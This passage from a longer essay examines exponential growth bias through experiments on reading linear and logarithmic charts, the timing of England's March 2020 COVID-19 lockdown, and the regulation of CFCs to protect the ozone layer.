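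But logarithmic charts are harder to read. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students invented case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on a linear chart for about half of them and a logarithmic chart for the rest.

| Task | Correct with linear chart | Correct with logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
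| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The students with logarithmic charts often read them as if they were linear. A point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 stands for about 300 cases, but many students read it as 500. About half thought that two equal steps upward meant equal numbers of new cases, although the later step meant many more.

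Finally, the students forecast the number of new Czech cases on day 10. The right answer was 640. Language students who saw the linear chart guessed 282 on average, and computer science students who saw it guessed 414. Students who saw the logarithmic chart guessed too high.

A larger American experiment found the same two problems with logarithmic charts. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 people the American death toll up to mid-April on either a linear or a logarithmic chart. When asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, 84 percent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of the logarithmic group. Both groups were about equally confident.

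The participants then forecast total deaths one week ahead. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic chart, and the true number was 54,256. Both groups overestimated, so exponential growth bias does not make every forecast during an epidemic too low. This forecast was also much easier than Hutzler's, since the death toll was no longer multiplying within days.

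A short lesson may help people read both linear and logarithmic charts. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed their students two slides of explanation and then repeated the questions. With the linear chart, the share who correctly predicted the Czech path rose from 61 to 93 percent. With the logarithmic chart, computer science students improved from 35 to 89 percent at reading off a value, while language students improved only from 50 to 58 percent. The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because the new charts also had extra labels and grid lines, and no group answered the questions twice without the lesson.

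A logarithmic chart is better for showing where a growing harm is heading, and a linear chart for showing how large it already is. If an agency publishes only the logarithmic chart, readers who ignore the axis may think the harm is levelling off.

### Forecasts, fear and distancing

In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues gave half of the participants three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine cases rising by the same number each day, and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants' estimates for the past week curved upward more than the others' did, though still less than actual cases had. They also supported social distancing more. Some of them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

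The third experiment is less open to that objection, because all participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time before forecasting 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to estimate the number at four earlier points, three days apart. Their final forecasts were on average 173 percent higher than those of people who answered in one step. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more, a difference that was statistically significant but not by a wide margin (p = 0.024).

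Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. Forecasts made in steps were 142 percent higher, and approval of limits on social contact rose by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time school attendance did not change significantly. The students who worked in steps also got an explicit hint to keep doubling, which may have helped them as much as the steps themselves.

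Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10 to 15 percent of participants answered carelessly or at random. Many had entered implausibly high numbers at the first step. Such answers raise the average forecast, so the 173 percent figure is less reliable than it looks.

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found no difference in opinion among 2,500 Canadians who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. More than half already gave staying at home the highest possible rating, which left little room for an increase.

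Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) reported in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* that a chart's scale affected views about closing businesses and wearing masks. The two randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly on any of these views until the researchers adjusted for participants' worry and understanding, which the charts themselves could have changed.

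In a survey for *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) showed 334 people in 43 countries three weeks of real case counts from unnamed countries and paid them for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks. For early-stage outbreaks, the median forecast for the fifth week was 1,081 cases, while the true average was 9,189. Across all the tasks, the typical participant underestimated the number of doublings over the two weeks by 46 percent.

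People with larger errors reported following safety advice less. They stayed at home less and were less careful to avoid gatherings, but they wore masks more. Banerjee and colleagues note that they cannot show the errors caused the behaviour.

For *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 people in Chile, China and Italy, and another 3,614 in the United States. They asked how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if one person infected two others on the first day and each infected person then infected two more per day. Only 13 to 22 percent in each country chose three weeks, which the researchers counted as correct.

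In Chile and Italy, people who chose three weeks were no more willing to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children at home or stay away from hospitals than people who chose two months. In China they were less willing. Fear was a better predictor in Italy and China. Italians who felt especially horrified by the virus put their chance of taking each precaution 6 to 11 percentage points higher than other Italians did. In China, fear was associated with greater willingness to take three of the four precautions, and in Chile with none.

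The survey question has a flaw. If every infected person infects two more each day and remains infectious, cases triple daily and the whole city is infected in about 13 days. Two weeks was therefore the right answer to the question as worded, but the researchers counted it as a mistake. Between 7 and 10 percent of respondents in each country chose it.

Two of the three countries were also poorly suited to showing a link between understanding exponential growth and taking precautions. Chileans put their chance of taking most precautions at around 90 percent, so understanding could hardly raise it. In China the total number of cases rose by only 0.12 percent during the survey, so a person who understood exponential growth could reasonably have relaxed. Italy was the fairest test, and fear was linked to precautions there, but understanding was not.

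In the United States, the researchers asked about policy instead of personal precautions, and understanding exponential growth did make some difference. In their model, a typical independent voter who chose three weeks had a 90 percent chance of worrying more about lifting restrictions too quickly than too slowly. The chance was almost 20 percentage points lower for one who chose a year.

The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate support for government measures from personal caution. Correcting forecasts raised support in both the American and the German experiments, though not for every measure. It is much less certain that correcting forecasts makes people more careful themselves, and none of these researchers observed behaviour directly. The evidence is also limited. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) found only about a dozen studies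 of the bias in infectious disease as of early 2022, and their methods differed too much to pool the results.

### How much the corrections helped

Converting the rise in each forecast into doublings makes the main corrections easier to compare.

| Correction | Rise in the typical forecast | Doublings gained | Doublings in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time instead of growth rate (Schonger and Sele) | 17-fold | 4.1 | 10 |
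| Estimating in three-day steps (Lammers and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.4 | 5 |
| Three-day steps with a hint to double (Jäckle and Ettensperger) | 2.4-fold | 1.3 | 5 |

Stating the doubling time recovered about 40 percent of the growth. Working in steps recovered roughly another quarter among people who already had the doubling time or could easily infer it. These figures are only roughly comparable because Schonger and Sele compared medians and the other researchers compared averages. The two corrections might work well together. Banerjee and colleagues found that people also made smaller errors when they saw case counts as numbers instead of a graph.

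A harm that doubles every year takes 6.6 years to grow from one percent of the lethal level to the lethal level. A forecaster who perceives 3.9 of every ten doublings, the Swiss median for students who saw a growth rate, would expect that growth to take 17 years. One who perceives eight of every ten, also a Swiss median, would expect it to take 8.3 years.

Suppose a government needs five years to respond and starts when it forecasts that five years are left. If it made the growth-rate error, it would actually have two years, and if it made the doubling-time error, it would have four. It would start on time only if it forecast the date correctly, as the typical student did when Schonger and Sele stated the doubling time and asked when cases would reach a million.

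## The English lockdown decision of March 2020

The British government's advisers in early 2020 included professional epidemic modellers, whose equations include compound growth, so they were unlikely to project a growing epidemic as a straight line, as many people do in experiments. Even so, the public inquiry into the pandemic concluded that England locked down at least a week too late. In the inquiry's second report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, its chair, Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month" and summed up the response as "too little, too late".

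Much of the evidence about what the advisers knew comes from Neil Ferguson, who led the epidemic modelling at Imperial College London and sat on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice in a crisis. He wrote *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) three years after the decision and had a reputation to defend, but the statement quotes minutes and emails from the time.

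### From the first warnings to the lockdown

On 28 January, Ferguson told an advisory committee on respiratory viruses that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three to four days. Britain was then testing only people who had symptoms and had either travelled to a high-risk area or met a confirmed case. On 11 February, SAGE's minutes recorded eight British cases, all infected abroad. Ferguson thought this count was uninformative, because the testing rules hardly allowed any other result. On 21 February, he wrote to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, that the government should assume the virus was already spreading inside the country until surveillance showed otherwise.

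Surveillance of people who had not travelled began on 25 February in the intensive care units of eight hospitals and through a network of family doctors. Officials expected to test about 300 samples in the first week. By 4 March they had found several infected people with no link to travel. SAGE met the next day, the day of England's first recorded death, and saw "no scientific grounds to move away from containment", the policy of tracing and isolating each case.

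By then the government also had a forecast of more than 500,000 deaths, which SAGE's modelling subgroup had issued as a warning on 2 March, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists but they were slow*. But the forecast gave no timeline for the deaths, and the government's action plan of 3 March still covered what to do "if" the virus began to spread locally.

If containment failed, the plan was mitigation, slowing the epidemic and lowering its peak while it passed through the population. The alternative was suppression, cutting contacts until each infected person infected fewer than one other on average and the epidemic shrank. Suppression works best when it starts as early as possible, but mitigation measures can wait until about a month before the peak. Ferguson recalls that all of SAGE's discussions of timing before 13 March assumed mitigation, so some of the delay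 was deliberate.

At the SAGE meeting on 10 March, Ferguson asked the officials from the prime minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He had the impression that they considered the projections unlikely. In an email later that day, he warned that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find the deaths unacceptable and have to change policy in the middle of a national crisis.

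At SAGE on 13 March, Ferguson asked the health service's representatives whether hospitals could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no, which he had never heard them say at SAGE before. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked everyone to stop non-essential contact and travel. The same day, Ferguson's team published Report 9, which called suppression the only viable strategy. The government announced school closures on 18 March, and on 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

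### Estimates of the doubling time

SAGE's minutes gave a doubling time that was too long until the day of the lockdown.

| Date in 2020 | Who made the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Ferguson, from cases in China | 3 to 4 days |
| 12 to 15 March | Ferguson's team, from daily British cases | 3.8 days |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5 to 6 days |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days |
| 20 March | SAGE's modelling subgroup, from intensive care patients | 3 to 5 days |
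| 23 March | SAGE, from intensive care patients | 3 to 4 days |

An epidemic that doubles every 5.5 days grows about 6-fold in two weeks, while one that doubles every three days grows 25-fold. If hospitals had room for 100 times as many patients as they held, they would fill up in 37 days at the slower rate and 20 days at the faster rate.

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave an earlier date for the revision than the one in the minutes. He told members of parliament in July 2020 that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March, when the modellers saw that the epidemic was doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. He later told the Inquiry that new information over the weekend of 14 and 15 March showed that the epidemic was larger and growing faster than expected.

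On Monday 16 March, cases might have been doubling every five to six days, according to SAGE's minutes, and Vallance said on television that people should expect a doubling every five days or so. Two days later SAGE still considered five to seven days reasonable, and advised that the measures already announced should have a significant effect if people complied. A doubling time as short as three days seems to have first appeared in the official papers on 20 March.

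If the minutes are accurate, SAGE did not spend the last week before the lockdown pressing hesitant ministers for much stricter measures. Vallance may be right about when SAGE began to grasp the size of the epidemic, since Ferguson also recalls that this happened between 13 and 16 March. SAGE seems to have recognised how fast the epidemic was growing about a week later, although Report 9, which it discussed on 16 March, included a scenario fitted to the faster 3.8-day doubling time.

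A doubling time of three days was probably too short an estimate. Confirmed British cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days, but laboratories were also testing far more people. They averaged 1,956 tests a day in the week to 8 March and 5,255 in the week to 15 March. New diagnoses in English hospitals from 16 to 22 March gave a doubling time of 3.7 days, and comparing that week with the next gave 4.2. Ferguson's best estimate for mid-March is about four days. At that rate the epidemic would grow 11-fold in two weeks, nearly twice as much as SAGE's figure implied.

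### Growth errors, late data and missing plans

SAGE's modellers knew how to compound, but the committee's growth rate was too low. This was not exponential growth bias in the usual sense, though the consequences are similar. Someone who believes the doubling time is 5.5 days when it is actually 3.7 allows for about two-thirds of the doublings, compared with the roughly 40 percent that Swiss students allowed for when they saw a daily growth rate.

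The missing cases were a larger problem. On 11 March, the most detailed list of British cases included 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. Even if that number had doubled every three days, it would have reached only about 160 by 21 March. Hospitals reported 2,156 coronavirus patients that day. Ferguson concludes that the 11 March data missed more than 90 percent of hospital cases and that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than the data indicated.

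To compare the two errors, suppose the hospitals would be full when they had 100 times as many patients as the data showed. A forecast based on those data and a doubling time of 5.5 days would put this 37 days away. Correcting the doubling time to 3.7 days shortens this to 25 days, and also adding the patients missing from the data shortens it to 11. The original forecast was therefore wrong by 26 days. The missing patients account for 14 of those days if the doubling time is corrected first, or 21 if the missing patients are added first.

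The data were poor partly because so few people were working on them. Ferguson recalls a handful of staff at Public Health England, the national health agency, working more than 18 hours a day by 13 March. He had sent some of his own team to help, and they returned describing chaos. Only 224 of the 745 cases on one list from 13 March had any entry for foreign travel. Without that information, it was hard to tell how far the virus was spreading inside the country.

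Late data do not explain why the government waited for proof. At 3.7 days per doubling, the three weeks between Ferguson's email to Whitty and the SAGE meeting of 13 March allowed 5.7 doublings, or 50-fold growth. The ten days from that meeting to the lockdown allowed at most another 2.7, or 6.5-fold growth. Most of the growth therefore took place while some advisers already suspected the virus was spreading but could not show how far.

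Hallett also found that none of the United Kingdom's four governments had anticipated needing a mandatory lockdown, although all knew that up to 80 percent of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared.

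Some of the delay came from judgements about policy. The BBC reported the Inquiry's finding that Whitty did not want the United Kingdom to be the first country to abandon containment. Ferguson says he did not press strongly for suppression before 13 March, partly because he believed that scientists should not decide policy and partly because he doubted that the country could sustain suppression until a vaccine arrived. His colleague Steven Riley did advocate suppression, in a paper that the modelling subgroup considered on 11 March.

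According to the BBC, Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. They would have needed to know the epidemic's size and growth rate, and in early March they knew neither well enough. Mitigation depended on choosing the right moment to act, so it was more vulnerable than suppression to an error in the estimated doubling time.

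Nobody tested ministers or their officials for exponential growth bias, so its share of the delay is unknown. The officials' apparent disbelief in the projections could have been a form of this bias, but people can also understand a forecast and still not believe it. The records contain much stronger evidence for late data and the choice of mitigation as causes of the delay.

### Deaths still to come

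Even a perfectly effective lockdown would not have immediately stopped deaths from rising. According to Ferguson, patients took about five days on average to develop symptoms, another four to reach hospital, and about two weeks from first symptoms to death. Those who died had therefore caught the virus about 19 days earlier on average, so daily deaths would have kept rising for almost three weeks after infections stopped rising. Those deaths were committed harm, because the infections that would cause them had already happened.

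The amount of committed harm depends on how fast the epidemic was growing. With a doubling time of 3.7 days, there are 5.1 doublings in nineteen days, so daily deaths would still rise about 35-fold even if infections abruptly stopped growing. A forecaster who believed the doubling time was 5.5 days would expect an 11-fold rise. The real increase was less abrupt, since people had already reduced their contacts before the lockdown and some patients died much sooner than others.

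Before the March 10 meeting, Ferguson and another SAGE modeller, John Edmunds, used the same delay to estimate the size of the epidemic. If one infected person in a hundred dies, each death implies about 100 infections roughly two weeks earlier. They assumed the epidemic had grown tenfold since then, so each death implied about 1,000 current infections. SAGE put the total at as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Ferguson now considers this much too low, because the country had probably missed many deaths as well.

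The delay also kept the government from seeing whether its measures worked. The effect of the restrictions of 16 March would not have appeared in hospital admissions until about 25 March. If the restrictions had failed completely, the epidemic would have grown more than fivefold in those nine days. Hallett points out that if the same restrictions had come earlier, the government would have had time to measure their effect, and a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

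Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimate that the risk to residents peaked on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Care home deaths peaked on average 13 days after hospital deaths. The lockdown reduced contacts between households but did much less to stop outbreaks in care homes, where residents and staff could not avoid one another.

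### A lockdown one week earlier or later

Knock and colleagues also estimated how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date. Their model divided the population by age and simulated how people in each of England's seven health service regions caught the virus, became infectious, and recovered or died. It represented care homes and hospitals separately. The researchers fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with different lockdown start dates.

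| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In the same model, extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by December, about a third as many as starting it a week earlier would have prevented in the first wave. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought its autumn measures forward.

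Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect with a simpler method in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Without modelling infection, they estimated three daily growth factors from confirmed cases: 1.21 before any measures took effect, 1.06 after voluntary distancing and 0.96 after the lockdown. They then moved both changes in growth a week earlier and calculated the deaths by assuming that the same share of confirmed cases would die.

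By this method, acting a week earlier would have prevented 74 percent of cases and about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. A lockdown of 35 days, instead of 69, would have brought new cases down to the level actually reached on 1 June. The 74 percent comes almost entirely from compounding. Cases that grow by 21 percent a day multiply 3.8 times in a week, so avoiding a week of growth leaves only 26 percent of them.

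The two studies' results are closer than they appear. Arnold and colleagues moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown earlier, whereas Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown. Moving only the lockdown in Arnold's simpler calculation lowers the reduction in cases to about 40 percent, close to the 47 percent reduction in deaths in Knock's model. Arnold's first growth factor may also be too high, because it comes from weeks when testing was expanding quickly.

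The Inquiry adopted the smaller estimate, rounded it to 23,000 lives, and said in its executive summary that modelling "has established" the figure. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this wording. The Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, accepted that "established" was too definitive but noted that the regulator had not questioned the Inquiry's conclusions. The objection was reasonable, because the interval in Knock's model runs from roughly 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

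*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the model rests on untestable assumptions and that a scenario is not a prediction. They also object that it was an exercise to inform policy, not a peer-reviewed study. But Knock and colleagues had published their model, with the same death estimates, in the journal *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

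Their objection about voluntary behaviour is stronger. Many people had reduced travel and social contact before 23 March, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of their own caution. Arnold's growth factors partly support this. Daily growth had fallen from 21 to 6 percent before the lockdown took effect, which means voluntary changes caused most of the slowdown.

Some of those changes may have begun before the government asked for them. Growth in confirmed cases slowed between 20 and 23 March, only three to six days after the voluntary measures began. Most tests then were of hospital patients, who had typically caught the virus about nine days earlier, so part of the slowdown probably came from people becoming more cautious around 11 to 14 March.

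However, cases were still growing by 6 percent a day, doubling every 12 days, and in Arnold's estimates they began to fall only in early April, about when the lockdown's effect would have started to show. Ferguson accepts that nobody will ever know whether voluntary measures alone could have suppressed the British epidemic. Sweden suppressed its epidemic with mostly voluntary measures, but took longer than Denmark or the United Kingdom to stop its growth. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the claim that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake, but blames the governments for leaving themselves no other choice.

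Neither study accounts for the harm that lockdowns do. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that official statistics tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risk from the response. This is a serious objection to long lockdowns, but not necessarily a reason to start them later. If Arnold and colleagues are roughly right, a lockdown that began a week earlier could have ended well before the actual one and done less damage.

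In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government (2026) acknowledged that the Inquiry had exposed "a failure to respond quickly enough" and broadly agreed with its 19 recommendations. By then it had drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk and revised its crisis handbook, which since April 2025 has recommended one cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. These changes could shorten the response time. The reply's list of key improvements includes nothing on detecting an epidemic sooner, although missed cases accounted for more of the lost time in March 2020 than the wrong doubling time did.

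## The ozone layer and the ban on CFCs

Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, is spread thinly through the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. It absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes sunburn and skin cancer and damages crops. In the twentieth century, a fast-growing industry began to destroy the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Governments stopped the industry's growth, and some acted years before anyone had measured any damage.

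Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s as safe refrigerants to replace poisonous or flammable gases. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean electronics.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs made good refrigerants because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Most of them disappear only when ultraviolet light splits them in the stratosphere, according to *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets* (2022), which asks whether astronomers could spot an alien industry by its CFCs. For CFC-12, one of the two most common types, the reactions are:

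CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction frees a chlorine atom. In the second, the chlorine removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the third, the removed oxygen atom bonds with another oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound.

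Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica because of the cold. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air that is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds back into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns in spring. The American ocean and atmosphere agency measures the resulting ozone hole every September and October (NOAA, 2026).

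### Growth before 1974

According to figures that the manufacturers later pooled, they produced about 150,000 tonnes of the two main compounds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in 1960, 560,000 in 1970 and 810,000 in 1974. Output grew by about 13 percent a year from 1960 to 1974, doubling in a little under six years. From 1970 to 1974 it grew more slowly, at just under 10 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about seven and a half years. Seven years is a fair round figure for the doubling time that governments faced.

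The British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972. Lovelock and two colleagues published the measurements in 1973 and wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then studied where CFCs would eventually go. In June 1974 they predicted that the gases would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. They expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time, even if production stopped growing.

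Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from CFC production figures, laboratory chemistry and what scientists knew about how air moves, without any measurements of the loss itself. A forecast of this kind can come long before the harm is large enough for instruments to detect.

### From the prediction to the treaty

In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community agreed in 1980 to cut its use in spray cans by only 30 percent.

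Progress then slowed, partly because the predicted damage shrank. The American National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at a constant rate. Its estimate rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16.5 percent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Officials who relied on these estimates had less reason in 1984 to regulate CFCs in refrigerators and foam than they had earlier to ban them in spray cans.

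In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out the reactions on polar clouds. American satellites had recorded the low values too, but software had flagged them as probable errors and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

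Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later played down the influence of the ozone hole on the talks because its cause was still uncertain. Research flights over Antarctica that September found high concentrations of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) where ozone was low, but most of the analysis came after the signing.

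In the late 1980s, countries would have had to cut releases of CFC-12 by about 80 percent to stop the amount in the air from rising. That amount was growing by about 4 percent a year even though sunlight removed about 1 percent, so new releases must have been adding about 5 percent. Cutting releases in half would have slowed the growth to about 1.5 percent a year.

Governments tightened the treaty once they had firm evidence that CFCs caused the hole. In London in 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and they set up a fund to help developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

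The treaty later had to address the substitutes for CFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) recounts that industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though less of it. Industry then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs.

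### Two response times

Governments agreed on a treaty limiting CFCs in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's prediction and two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The two-year figure understates how long the response took, because by 1985 scientists had studied CFCs for more than a decade, American companies had already removed them from most spray cans, and diplomats had been discussing a convention for several years. Governments would have been very unlikely to sign the treaty in 1987 if they had first heard of CFCs in 1985.

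Both figures understate the response time, because the 1987 limits were too weak to stop CFCs from accumulating. If the 1996 phase-out in industrial countries counts as the effective measure, the response took 22 years from the prediction and 11 from the discovery of the hole.

On the other hand, production had already stopped growing. The manufacturers' figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell to about 640,000 tonnes in 1980 and were back at about 810,000 in 1987, the same as in 1974. Some American consumers had stopped buying spray cans even before the ban, and a recession in the mid-1970s also reduced demand. (Output of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, did grow quickly in the 1980s.)

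Because releases of the two main compounds stayed roughly level, the amount in the air rose roughly linearly and about doubled in the 13 years before the treaty. If releases had kept doubling every seven years, the amount would have grown about 3.6-fold in that time. The early bans and boycotts were inexpensive and incomplete, but they gave diplomats time to negotiate.

### A world without regulation

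Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and their production grew by 3 percent a year. Their model calculated sunlight, chemistry and air movements together, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change the winds, which in turn affected the ozone.

In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. Heavy losses near the poles occurred all year instead of only in spring. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

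Global average ozone loss grew almost fourfold between 2020 and 2065, doubling about every 23 years, as production did. Someone who tracked it could have forecast the later loss reasonably well.

In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, however, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Stronger upward winds had gradually cooled the air there until the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole could begin. Neither linear nor exponential extrapolation from local ozone measurements could have predicted this collapse, because there was no trend to extend. Only someone who understood the chemistry and monitored the temperature could have predicted it.

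The simulation's growth rate of 3 percent a year was cautious compared with growth before 1974, but it would still multiply production about 12-fold between 1980 and 2065. At 10 percent a year, production would grow as much in 26 years, and if it doubled every year, in less than four. But unregulated demand might have levelled off once most households had a refrigerator, so the simulation is a better guide to what CFCs could do than to how much people would have produced. It also did not estimate deaths, so it cannot be used to work out what share of the lethal level a 67 percent ozone loss would be.

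### Damage that outlasts the ban

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone layer will take decades to recover because CFCs break down slowly. On average, CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years and CFC-12 for about 100. Even with no new releases, half of the CFC-11 would still be there after 35 years and half of the CFC-12 after 70. Old refrigerators and foam also still leak CFCs.

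The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish an official assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to current policies. The Antarctic date is 70 years after industrial countries stopped producing CFCs and 92 years after the prediction. The next full assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026 and may change these dates.

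WMO also reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. Weather can hide such slow progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but an unusually strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA still considers recovery on track for later this century. The 2026 hole covered 25 million square kilometres on average, and Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, said it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

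The treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. This exemption could now slow the ozone layer's recovery. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge it in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

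Monitoring has exposed one serious violation. In 2018, atmospheric chemists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. Discovering the problem took about six years, even with the treaty and monitoring instruments in place. The treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations for poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on how to run them.

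If CFCs had grown faster, more harm would already have been unavoidable by the time they were banned. Air takes about five years to travel from the ground to the stratosphere over Antarctica, so the chlorine there reflects what was in the lower atmosphere five years earlier. If a gas doubles every seven years, the lower atmosphere holds about 1.6 times as much of it as it did five years earlier. If the gas doubles every year, the lower atmosphere holds 32 times as much, and a ban would not stop it from reaching the stratosphere.

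### Whether the success could be repeated

The ban on CFCs is good evidence that governments can act on a predicted harm. The United States banned most CFC spray cans based on a chemical mechanism and a model, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. By reducing chlorine, the ban also gave some protection against damage the model had missed, which came from chlorine reactions on polar clouds that nobody had foreseen.

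Still, the mechanism alone did not lead governments to phase out CFCs. It led several to ban a use that consumers could easily give up, but when the estimates of damage fell in the early 1980s, most of those governments did little more. Governments adopted stricter limits after scientists had measured a large loss of ozone and traced it to CFCs. Richard Stolarski, an ozone scientist who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

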